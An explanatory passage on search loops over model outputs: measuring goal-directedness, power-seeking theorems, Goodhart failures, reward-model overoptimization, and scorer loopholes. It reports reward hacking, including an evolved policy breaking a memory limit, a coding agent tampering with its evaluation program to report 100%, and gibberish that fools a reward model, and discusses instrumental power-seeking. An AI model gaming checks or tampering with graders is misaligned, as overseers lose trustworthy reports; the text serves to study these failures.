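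Dividing a system into parts can also hide its agency. In a common reinforcement learning design, an *actor* chooses actions using scores from a *critic*, which is trained only to predict rewards accurately. A diagram that treats the critic as the sole agent wrongly implies that nothing in the system is trying to affect the world. A coarser diagram that merges the two parts avoids this error. The same mistake is easy to make with a generator that only writes and a scorer that only predicts.

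The method's proof of correctness assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, so the method may miss a clumsy agent that fails to react. The result also depends on which variables the tester includes. If the model of the system leaves out the real goal, the method labels one of the steps towards it as the goal.

### Measuring the degree of goal-directedness

Other researchers treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. MacDermott and colleagues measure how goal-directed behaviour is by how well one can predict it by assuming that it optimizes a given goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes and criticises this measure, which gives random choices the lowest value and uniquely optimal choices the highest. By this standard, best-of-100 is strongly directed towards predicted clicks, since its winner outscores about 99% of the generator's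 possible lines on average, while a single draft outscores half of them.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a wandering mouse and a determined one look the same. Even when a mouse runs to the cheese, its behaviour in one maze may not show whether it wants that piece, any cheese or just food. With two mice, each animal's best move may depend on its guess about the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible.

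Someone testing a loop should first check how much the candidates' scores vary, because the test will show nothing if all 100 candidates get nearly the same score. A loop that maximizes predicted clicks behaves exactly like one that maximizes predicted clicks from customers under 40 until the environment changes so that younger and older customers respond differently, and the tester can't tell the two loops apart before then.

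A system may miss a goal because it lacks the capability to reach it or because it doesn't use the capability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far models use their capabilities towards a goal. It tests the separate skills that a task needs, then compares the model's results on the whole task with what those skills would allow. Most of the models it tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed, though those models are now old. In a search loop, coverage corresponds to capability, and selection determines how much of it the loop uses.

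In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) count a policy as goal-directed if it is nearly optimal for many reward functions that give reward in only a few situations. This measure is easier to compute, but they tested it mainly on toy problems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines probes of a model's internal states with controlled changes to its environment and tasks that have several goals. Controlled changes are the easiest method to apply to a search loop, because an engineer can alter one component at a time.

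### Retargetable rules and the options they favour

A system is *retargetable* if it pursues a different goal when someone changes only a parameter, such as its scorer. This property makes search loops useful, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that it also tends to lead to power-seeking.

The example starts from a position in the video game Pac-Man where the player can die to a nearby ghost, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so a player that maximizes its score stays alive under two thirds of the scorings. For every scoring that gives death the 10, swapping death's score with the cherry's or the apple's produces two different scorings that give a fruit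 the 10.

The theorem generalizes this count. Suppose A and B are sets of outcomes, and for every scoring under which the rule favours A, n swaps each produce a scoring under which it favours B. Suppose also that all the scorings produced this way are different. Then, among all the rearrangements of any scoring, the rule favours B under at least n times as many as it favours A. If B is the larger set because reaching it requires staying alive, keeping access or gathering resources, the rule favours doing those things under most scorings. Turner and Tadepalli call this seeking power, where power means the ability to reach many different outcomes.

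The theorem doesn't require a maximizer. It covers these rules, among others:

- taking the outcome with the highest score, or with the lowest;
- choosing at random with exponential weights, as in soft best-of-n;
- picking at random from everything above a threshold;
- picking at random from the top few percent of a uniform distribution;
- drawing k outcomes uniformly at random and keeping the best.

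Making a rule less greedy doesn't by itself remove the tendency, but a rule that always makes the same choice, whatever the scores, doesn't have it.

The last item on the list is best-of-n with a generator that produces every outcome equally often, which no language model does. Suppose instead that 98% of a generator's plans for the Pac-Man position end in death, 1% with the cherry and 1% with the apple. With 34 draws or fewer, best-of-n returns death more often than a fruit under all six scorings, including those that rank death last. With 35 to 68 draws, it returns a fruit more often under the two scorings that rank death last. From 69 draws on, it does so under four of the six, as in the original example. So when a generator strongly favours one outcome, changing the scoring may not change the most likely result until there are enough draws.

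Turner and Tadepalli make a similar point about the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge. An older learning algorithm, DQN, never finds its way out of the first room, so no change to its rewards can send it elsewhere. If an algorithm explores better, swapping the reward for a key in the first room with the reward for a sword further on can make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable.

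### Does a search over text qualify?

The options in a text search are strings of words, not states of the world, and far more of them are long than short. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 times as many ten-token texts as nine-token texts. Applied directly to texts, the counting argument would predict a preference for length, which has nothing to do with power. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes. For example, turning a steering wheel at random rarely takes a car far, but driving to a random destination usually does.

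The theorem has implications for power only if the score depends on what happens after the text takes effect and some candidates can bring about the outcomes in the larger set. A loop that scores real clicks meets the first condition in a limited way. The theorem also requires that the system could receive the rearranged scorings, but a shop that scores only clicks, sales or unsubscriptions will never use most of them.

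Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can't predict behaviour by counting scorings. The paper criticises an earlier theorem by Turner and other colleagues about optimal policies, but the 2022 theorem counts in the same way. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more rearrangements that favour crime without making crime any more likely.

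Thorstad also replaces the single state "shut down" with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. The count now predicts that most agents will enter the network. Either this solves the problem, or agents would treat the network much like an ordinary shutdown and the original count was no guide to their behaviour.

The objection is strong against a prediction about one particular system, since nobody picks a scorer at random. But Thorstad's reassurance depends on agents learning values reasonably well, and a click predictor has no notion of right and wrong. For a loop with a crude scorer, the evidence about scoring errors matters more than either argument. By contrast, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the idea that agents with different goals will seek power. According to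 the paper, the idea should predict behaviour better where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which no newsletter tool has.

### Five changes to make

A tester can turn these criteria into five changes, made one at a time:

1. Swap the scorer. Replace predicted clicks with, say, predicted unsubscriptions, and keep everything else. If the outputs move towards the new target, the system is retargetable, and the scorer supplies at least part of its goal.
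2. Block the usual route to a high score. Reject every line that mentions a problem with an order, then run the search again. If the score returns by another route, the system is directed towards the score and not just towards one habit.
3. Change what an action does. Have the mail program cut every subject line to 30 characters, for example, and give the system time to find out. This is the experiment that Kenton and colleagues' definition calls for.
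4. Clear the memory between rounds. Delete stored winners, histories and anything fitted to earlier results. The drop in performance shows how much the system had accumulated.
5. Remove the loop. Take a single draft from the same generator with the same prompt and tools. Whatever behaviour remains comes from the generator.

The second change needs a number. Let S be the average score before the block, S′ the score after it, and S₀ the average score of a single draft. The share of the search's gain that survives is

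(S′ − S₀)/(S − S₀)

If single drafts score 3%, the search reached 9% and the blocked search reaches 7.5%, three quarters of the gain survives.

Sampling is random, so two runs with the same setup will differ. The tester therefore needs repeated runs and, for comparison, a change that shouldn't matter, such as renaming a log file. If a kind of output appears in 4 of 20 runs before a change and 12 of 20 after it, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Changes that affect real people should first be tried in a simulation or on test accounts.

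### Three newsletter systems

The first system takes a single draft from a generator that continues the prompt, with no planning of its own. The second generates 100 drafts and picks the one that a fixed click predictor scores highest. The third uses feedback from real customers. Each week the generator writes ten lines, and the shop mails each one to 200 customers. The line with the most clicks goes to everyone else, and the record of past winners goes into the next week's prompt. The table gives the results these designs imply.

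| Change | Single draft | Best-of-100 by predicted clicks | Loop that learns from real clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the scorer | No scorer to swap | New choices at once | New choices from the next mailing, with old winners still in the prompt |
| Block the usual route | Next most likely kind of line | Best remaining line among the drafts | Best remaining line, then new ones over several weeks |
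| Change what a message does | No reaction | No reaction until someone refits the predictor | Reaction after some mailings |
| Clear the memory | No effect | No effect | Return to the starting prompt |
| Remove the loop | No effect | Fall to the single-draft level | Fall to the single-draft level, or higher if the winners stay in the prompt |

The second system selects well, but it is an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense only together with the people who refit its predictor, while the third is an agent without them.

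Clearing the third system's files doesn't erase all of its memory, because some of it is in the customers. Those who unsubscribed after a false alarm stay unsubscribed, and those who learned to ignore the shop's messages still ignore them. To restore the starting conditions, a tester would need new customers as well as an empty log.

A short trial can also miss what this loop will do. If the generator writes a false alarm once in 200 lines, ten lines a week contain one about 5% of the time, so the first appears after about 20 weeks on average. A three-week trial would miss it 86% of the time. Once it appears, it will probably win. An honest line with a 3% click rate gets about six clicks from 200 customers, and the luckiest of ten such lines gets about ten. A false alarm with a 9% rate gets about 18. After that, the prompt includes the false alarm as an example to imitate. Groups this small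 can reveal a large exploit but are too noisy to show modest improvements, so the loop may find the exploit before it learns anything useful.

### What the loops lack, and what the generator may bring

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is less demanding than that of Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose criteria for goal-directedness include self-awareness, planning, coherence and flexibility. Even the third system mostly lacks these traits. The record it keeps from week to week gives it some continuity, but it doesn't plan a sequence of newsletters or model itself.

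The search also can't favour subject lines that keep the tool running, because no line affects whether the shop runs it next week. If the shop instead cancels the tool whenever the click rate falls below 4%, any line that keeps clicks up also keeps the tool running. After a year, the tools still running will mostly be those that kept clicks up, by whatever means, even if none of them represents shutdown. To find out whether a system responds to shutdown itself, a tester can change the cancellation rule in a simulation, tell the system about the change, and look for changes in its outputs that the score doesn't explain.

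All this assumes that the generator only writes drafts. Current models trained to reason don't fit that assumption well, because they already do some searching in their private reasoning. If the prompt mentions that the shop counts clicks, such a model may write for clicks even without a scorer. Kenton and colleagues' claim that a frozen policy generally can't adapt also fits these models poorly, because they can adapt to what they read without changing their weights, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC Prize's games.

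Before testing the loop, the tester should try each change on the bare generator by describing it in the prompt. If a single draft gets shorter when the prompt says that customers see only 30 characters, the tester can't attribute that reaction to the loop.

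## Why a higher score stops meaning a better output

The tests in the last section show how firmly a system steers towards a high score. A system can pass all of them and still return poor outputs, because the score is only a proxy for what people want. Goodhart's law predicts that the score will stop tracking what people want under enough optimization, but it doesn't predict how or how soon, which depends on the kind of error the scorer makes.

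### Four kinds of failure

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, distinguished four kinds of Goodhart failure. Each can occur when a loop selects among model outputs.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Suppose a language model rates 100 translations, and its ratings vary somewhat from run to run. The highest-rated translation is probably good, but its rating is probably too high.

*Extremal* failure happens when a pattern that holds for ordinary outputs breaks down at the extremes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer answers are better. If those answers ran from 50 to 300 words, the pattern may have been real in that range, but a search that reaches 3,000 words applies it where it is false.

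*Causal* failure happens when the score tracks something that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Careful reports tend to contain many references, so a scorer that counts references will pick out careful reports from a set of independent drafts. But if the loop feeds the count back to the generator and prompts it for a higher one, the generator can add references to a careless report. This failure is therefore a bigger problem for hill-climbing and prompt search, which change outputs in response to the score, than for best-of-n.

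*Adversarial* failure occurs when someone with a different goal arranges for outputs that serve that goal to score highly. For example, a seller who learns that a shopping assistant's scorer favours detailed comparisons can fill a web page with comparisons that the seller's product wins. The generator can have the same effect. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a generator whose better answers also carried a particular bias. Four reward models that preferred unbiased answers in a separate test still gave the biased ones higher average scores during best-of-n sampling, because those answers were better written. In such a case, the search spreads the bias even though the scorer judges quality correctly.

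### Noise wastes part of the search

The effect of pure noise can be worked out exactly. Let V be the true value of a draft and X the scorer's error, so that the score is

U = V + X

Suppose V and X are independent, and each is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is their sum, which is normal with variance 2 and so has standard deviation √2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2, or 3.55.

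V and X have the same distribution and contribute to the sum in the same way, so for any given sum, each makes up half of it on average. The winner's true value therefore averages 1.77, and the other 1.77 is luck.

The search still helped, since a single random draft has an average value of 0. But with a perfect scorer, the search would have found a draft worth 2.51 among the same 100, and would have needed only 16 drafts to reach 1.77.

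If the error and the true value have different variances, the true value's share of the winning score, measured from the average, is

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

When the error is twice as spread out as the true value, the share falls to one fifth. The winning score then averages 5.61, and the winner's true value averages 1.12. The worse scorer therefore gives the higher winning score, so a team that compared two scorers by their winning scores would choose the wrong one.

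Under this model, more draws always help. Best-of-1,000 averages a score of 4.58 and a true value of 2.29. Gao and colleagues point out that if this kind of noise were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the score. A fall in quality must therefore have another cause.

### Rare errors of enormous size

The errors could also have a different distribution. Suppose true values again follow a standard normal distribution, and a scorer measures them exactly except for a fault that affects one draft in 1,000, regardless of quality. The fault adds a huge random number to the score, so every affected draft outranks every unaffected one, and the order among affected drafts is unrelated to their quality.

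| Draws | Chance that a faulty draft wins | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.02 |

Up to 100 draws, this scorer does better than the noisy one above. By 5,000 draws, the search returns a draft that scores very high but is no better than a random one. A tester who compared scores with true values on 300 drafts would have a 74% chance of seeing no fault.

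*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general version. It calls an error *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When two independent quantities have a very large sum, both are usually fairly large if they are normally distributed, but if they are heavy-tailed, usually one is enormous and the other is ordinary. So an extreme score is evidence of a good draft and some luck when errors are normal, but of an enormous error when they are heavy-tailed.

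The theorem applies when the error in a draft's score is independent of the draft's true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As a threshold t rises, the average true value of drafts scoring above t approaches the average over all drafts. If the errors instead have a very light tail, as normal errors do, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value above t grows without limit.

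A limit on KL divergence also fails when the scorer's errors have heavy tails. Suppose a generator writes some output once in a billion draws, and the scorer mistakenly gives it a million points. Raising its probability to one in 10,000 increases the average score by 100, but the KL divergence from the original distribution is only about 0.001 nats, compared with 1.40 nats for best-of-10.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two reward models of the time, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts that a chat model wrote. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, and one test was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too. However, the theorem about thresholds assumes that errors are independent of quality, and the researchers doubt that this is true of real errors.

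*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to best-of-n when true value has an upper limit, as when an answer is either right or wrong. With independent normal errors, the winner's true value approaches the maximum as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off below the maximum. With heavier tails, it eventually falls back to the average. A closer correlation between score and true value delays this fall but doesn't prevent it.

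Whether the scorer's errors are independent of an answer's quality matters as much as the shape of their tail. Suppose half of a generator's answers are good and half are bad. Scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for good answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for bad ones, perhaps because the scorer has seen few answers that are wrong in unusual ways. The higher-scoring of two draws is good 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a single draw. The highest-scoring of 100 draws is good only about 11% of the time, because bad answers outnumber good ones by almost 200 to one among scores above 5. Gui and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the errors are most spread out for poor outputs. In one of their simulations, search did worse than a random choice, even though the scorer ranked pairs of outputs with up to 83% accuracy.

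### The overoptimization curve

Finding out which of these patterns a real scorer follows takes experiments, which are expensive because someone has to determine the true value of thousands of selected outputs. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided the expense by using a model instead of people.

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and declared its scores to be the truth. They called it the *gold* reward model.
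2. The gold model compared pairs of answers and marked the better one in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those verdicts. These were the proxies.
4. A generator wrote many answers to each request, a proxy picked the best of n, and the gold model scored the pick.

The gold score rose as n grew, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers found that one formula fitted the gold score well:

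true reward = d · (a − b·d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the search's answers and the generator's, and a plain draw has a reward of 0. The numbers a and b depend on the proxy. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then accurately predicted new results for up to 60,000.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2. The reward peaks where a − 2bd = 0, so d = 2.5 and the divergence is d² = 6.25 nats. The divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, so the reward peaks at n of about 1,400.

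| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. A hundred draws give 94% of the best possible reward, and going 40 times past the peak loses only 7% of it. But the position of the peak is sensitive to b. If b doubles to 0.4, the best n drops from 1,400 to about 12.

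Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion. The reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, so the larger model did not exploit the proxy more.

Gao and colleagues attribute the a term's shortfall from the proxy score to noise. They attribute the b term mainly to extremal failure, because the kind of noise they modelled can't make quality fall. They didn't expect their models to be capable of adversarial strategies, and they warn against extrapolating the formula to models that are. The curve describes only best-of-n. Reinforcement learning on the same proxies used much more divergence for the same gain and followed a different formula, so an engineer can't use a tree search's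 divergence to determine its safe depth.

The main weakness of the experiment is its gold model. If people prefer answers that merely look right, the gold model learned that preference too, and such answers count as good.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and as many as 8,192 draws. They wanted to know how much search a given amount of preference data can support. Their theory treats the true rewards of answers as independent normal draws and bounds the gain from any search by

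σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the true rewards, K the divergence, M the number of comparisons in the training data, and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a request. Once K passes the logarithm on the right, more search can't raise the bound. Since K grows like log n, ten times as much data can support at most about ten times as many draws.

In the experiments, the highest gold reward that a proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

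### When more draws give worse answers

In 2025, Khalaf and colleagues precisely defined this decline for searches run at inference time, when a finished model answers requests. Their definition applies to any search with a setting that raises both the average score and the KL divergence, such as n in best-of-n. *Inference-time reward hacking* occurs if the true reward starts to fall at some value of that setting, called the *hacking threshold*, while the score and the divergence keep rising.

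They also proved a theorem that the true reward changes direction at most once as the search gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If the theorem applies, an engineer who finds a peak knows that there is no better one further on.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it needs another condition. The reason is easiest to see from a formula that Gui and colleagues also use. Rank a generator's outputs by score from u = 0 to u = 1, and let Q(u) be the average true value at rank u. The winner's average true value is

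∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

Best-of-n amplifies outputs at rank u by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its weight moves up the ranking as n grows. Suppose that the outputs in the top 0.01% and those between the top 1% and the top 10% are right, and the rest are wrong. Best-of-25 is right 71% of the time, best-of-500 about 6% and best-of-50,000 over 99%. As n grows from 1, accuracy rises, falls and then rises again. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve can't turn more often than Q, the true quality along the ranking. A single peak is therefore guaranteed only if Q rises and then falls just once.

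The formula also explains why a scorer can do well on benchmarks and badly in a search. With 64 draws, the highest-scoring output comes from the top 1% of the scorer's ranking 47% of the time. A scorer that is wrong about all of that 1% and right about the rest would lose little accuracy on a test that samples outputs evenly, but nearly half of its picks in the search would be bad.

Khalaf and colleagues built a case like this by generating 60,000 summaries of one text and scoring them with a reward model. They defined the true reward as equal to the score except among the highest scores, where it fell as the score rose. As the number of draws increased, the true reward from best-of-n rose and then fell, as the theorem predicts. Even when only the top 5% of summaries were affected, a well-tuned soft best-of-n got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws on,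 when the selected summary comes from the top 5% more than nine times in ten.

A more realistic test used proxies with 44 million parameters, each trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. Each proxy then chose among up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 requests. With some proxies, the gold model's score rose and then fell as the search widened. Others disagreed with the gold model from the start, so the best results came from not searching at all.

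### What happens with current reward models

These proxies were tiny, and the gold models stood in for people. Tasks with checkable answers avoid the need for a stand-in. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, write up to 512 answers per problem and used a publicly available reward model to choose one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. BigBench-Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

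| Problems | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 |

On BigBench-Hard, the search eventually chose wrong answers almost every time. Results with two newer but very small reward models also rose and then fell on GSM8K.

Gui and colleagues found much less decline in quality. They used public data with 32 answers per request from four generators, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, quality fell rarely, and only in programming. In a second test, four reward models chose among 256 answers to each GSM8K and MATH-500 problem. When the reward models were given both question and answer, as they normally would be, the quality of the chosen answers showed no statistically clear decline for any of them.

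With one scorer, accuracy did decline when the scorer saw only the answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at four draws and was six percentage points lower at 256. When a placeholder replaced the question, the decline became too small to distinguish from chance, so the missing question was not the whole explanation. The unusual input format seems to have mattered, which would make this an extremal failure, where a scorer is used outside the conditions of its training.

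The two studies used different generators and scorers, and Yu and colleagues sampled twice as many answers, so the results don't contradict each other. But they do show that a decline on one task with one scorer is weak evidence about other tasks or scorers. A curve that is still rising also doesn't rule out a fall at larger sample sizes. In simulations, Gui and colleagues gave one scorer errors with only slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution. In theory, the quality of the answers it picks must eventually fall back to the average, but quality was still improving at 512 draws.

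Reward models also have consistent biases that a search will amplify well before any peak in output quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even state-of-the-art reward models have several biases, including one towards the writing style of familiar language models. A generator built on the same base model as its scorer may therefore receive inflated scores regardless of the quality of its answers.

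### Text that a learned scorer overrates

Some outputs, called *adversarial examples*, get a high score from a learned scorer although any reader would reject them. Their existence is almost unavoidable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. A reward model trained on 300,000 comparisons has seen at most 600,000 answers, nearly all of them sensible. It still assigns a score to every other text, but its training did not ensure that those scores are accurate.

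The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason. People judge an answer by many qualities, such as truth, tone and safety, but a reward model compresses them into one number, so very different answers can receive the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may tie. The score still tends to reflect features that are easy to detect, such as length, confident tone and neat formatting, and these are easier to produce than a correct argument. If the two proofs tie and the generator writes fabricated ones more often, a search will usually return a fabricated one.

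Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, show how large the errors can be. They attacked a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. An automated search that used only the model's scores found meaningless strings of text that averaged 43.8 points, while answers by GPT-5 averaged 17.5. All 800 strings in the final test scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same request. Random strings averaged −3.4, so the model overrates only particular meaningless strings, which a tester who tried random ones would not have found.

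Best-of-n with an ordinary generator will almost never return gibberish of this kind. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings that their 7-billion-parameter reward model overrated. A chat model would write the highest-scoring one about once in 10⁵⁸² draws, and it scored only about two points above an ordinary answer. The chance that best-of-n returns a given string is at most n times the chance of drawing it once, so no feasible number of draws would make this one likely.

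Best-of-n can go wrong when the scorer overrates text that is fluent enough for the generator to write occasionally, like the dangerous dose in the medicine example.

A search with memory can go much further. A hill-climbing loop can't distinguish a change that improves the text from one that only raises the score, so odd phrases that the scorer overrates accumulate as quickly as real improvements to a program.

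## Loopholes that search finds in scoring programs

A scorer written as ordinary code only counts, compares and runs tests, so the odd phrases that make a learned scorer overrate a text have no effect on it. But it enforces only the conditions that its programmers thought to include, which is how AdaEvolve's scheduler could win while skipping nearly all of its transactions.

Search finds three kinds of loophole. In the simplest, a *missing constraint*, the scorer omits a rule that everyone took for granted, so the winning output is useless even on the tasks used in the search. A search can also *memorize the search set*, producing outputs that do well on those tasks and badly on new ones. And when the scorer is a language model, an output can *persuade the judge* if the model accepts the output's claims about itself.

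### Constraints that nobody wrote down

When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache, which can take up more memory than the model's weights. An eviction policy is a program that chooses which tokens' results to discard before the model starts its answer. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for better policies using OpenEvolve, the public imitation of AlphaEvolve. Each policy had to rank the tokens and return the k highest. The scorer measured how well the model could still find and use information from the prompt.

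Two of four runs produced policies that scored 95.6 on the full test, at a setting that should have discarded 88% of the tokens. The researchers thought this was suspiciously close to the 95.7 the model scored with its whole cache, so they inspected the tokens and found that both policies had kept every one. The code still ranked the tokens, but an edit had deleted `[-k:]`, the part that kept only the last k entries of the ranked list. The scorer never checked the list's length against the limit. With `[-k:]` restored, the policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, below the 70.6 scored by the best existing method in the comparison.

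The same thing happened in a run of 1,500 rounds. By round 1,073 the search had found an honest policy that scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the best policy in the paper. In round 1,264 a policy that kept every token got the highest score yet, 95.6, and the search did not retain the honest one. This time the missing characters were in a part of the program marked off limits by comments. The prompt didn't mention those comments, and the software that applied the edits didn't enforce them.

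Search is especially likely to exploit this kind of gap because breaking the rule raises the score. Keeping more of the cache generally helps the model answer, so the search favours policies that exceed the limit. The same applies to any scorer that measures quality without checking how much memory, time or money a solution uses.

Checks in mathematics can have gaps too. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a report on AlphaEvolve's work on mathematical problems, describes verifiers that tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and a program checks it only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) would pass because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

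A program can also redefine the operations that a scorer uses to check it. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, one user recalls that the system created a new kind of list and redefined its length. A scorer that checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the program's code returns. AlphaEvolve's developers had built an assistant that looked for common loopholes before each search began, but new ones still commonly appeared during the search.

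Some loopholes let the search see information it should not have. *Build, Don't Play* (2026) describes AI agents that built a player for the strategy game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. One version tried out moves on copies of the game, which seemed to raise its rate of first places by 23.6 percentage points. But each copy included the state of the random-number generator, so the search saw the actual upcoming shop offers and combat results, a mistake that no simulated score had revealed. When the agents gave each copy fresh random numbers, the gain became −0.65 points, with a margin of 1.14.

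### Memorizing the search set

A scorer that checks exactly the right thing can still give misleading results if it uses the same few tasks every time. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) kept a coding agent's model fixed and searched for better harnesses, including its prompts, tools and control code. In one set of tasks, the agent had to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The scorer checked whether the code passed the project's tests and whether a known attack on it failed. On the 30 tasks used for the search, the agent's code passed both checks 46.7% of the time with the starting harness.

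One variant of the search let the model that proposed changes read the grader's raw error messages, and accepted any change that didn't lower the pass rate on the tests. It scored 100% on both the tests and the attacks. The researchers then read records of the winning harness's runs and found that the code it wrote was not secure. A patch can stop a known attack without removing the weakness behind it, for example by rejecting the exact input that the attack uses. In this sense the scorer was also missing a constraint, though Yu and colleagues blame accepting changes by their score on the same tasks that the search was optimizing.

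The agent had not tampered with the grader, because the researchers restored the scoring files before each evaluation. When they deliberately removed this protection, the agent immediately tampered with the evaluation program, and its reported scores were 100% on every measure.

Memorization is easier to see in the results of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a rival method tested on the same tasks. One of its harnesses assumed that every task involved a program reading past the end of a block of memory while decoding text. Another listed fixes that all assumed a program writing past the end. These assumptions were right often enough on the search tasks to raise the share of attacks stopped by 20 percentage points. On 30 other tasks, with types of crash that the search hadn't seen, the gain was zero. Harmony Harness gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20.0 on the new types.

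A search can memorize without writing down any answers. Economists often try several versions of a statistical model, with different variables, formulas or estimation rules, and report the one that fits best. They have worried for decades that the winner of this *specification search* may fit by luck. Shin (2026) automated the process with the coding agent Claude Code in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one, and a simple average of the forecasts is famously hard to beat.

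The agent edited a single script, and a fixed program scored each version by its forecast errors over 65 quarters from 2000 to 2016. The loop kept an edit if the errors shrank. Three separate runs tried 661 versions in total. Shin added the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the runs had ended. The table gives the errors relative to those of the simple average, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

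| Run | Versions tried | 2000–2016, used in the search | 2017–2025, new data | New data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

On the search data, all three runs beat the simple average and a version of the original method whose settings were chosen with hindsight. On the new data, run 3 was worse than the simple average, and run 2's advantage shrank from 49% to 19%. With only 36 new quarters, none of the differences from the simple average is statistically significant, so the two runs that still beat it may have done so partly by luck. Shin also warns that the language model may have learned about the later years in training.

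As with the lucky prompts in GEPA's searches, selection alone can produce an apparent gain. If 200 independent forecasting rules were no better than the simple average, and their errors on the search data varied around its error with a standard deviation of 5%, the best would look about 14% better, which is run 1's entire gain on that data. Reading the winning script would not reveal the problem, because the apparent gain would come from how the script was chosen. In a smaller example from *Build, Don't Play*, the best of many saved versions of the player seemed to gain 1.2 to 2.1 points on the random seeds used to choose it, but lost 0.7 on new ones.

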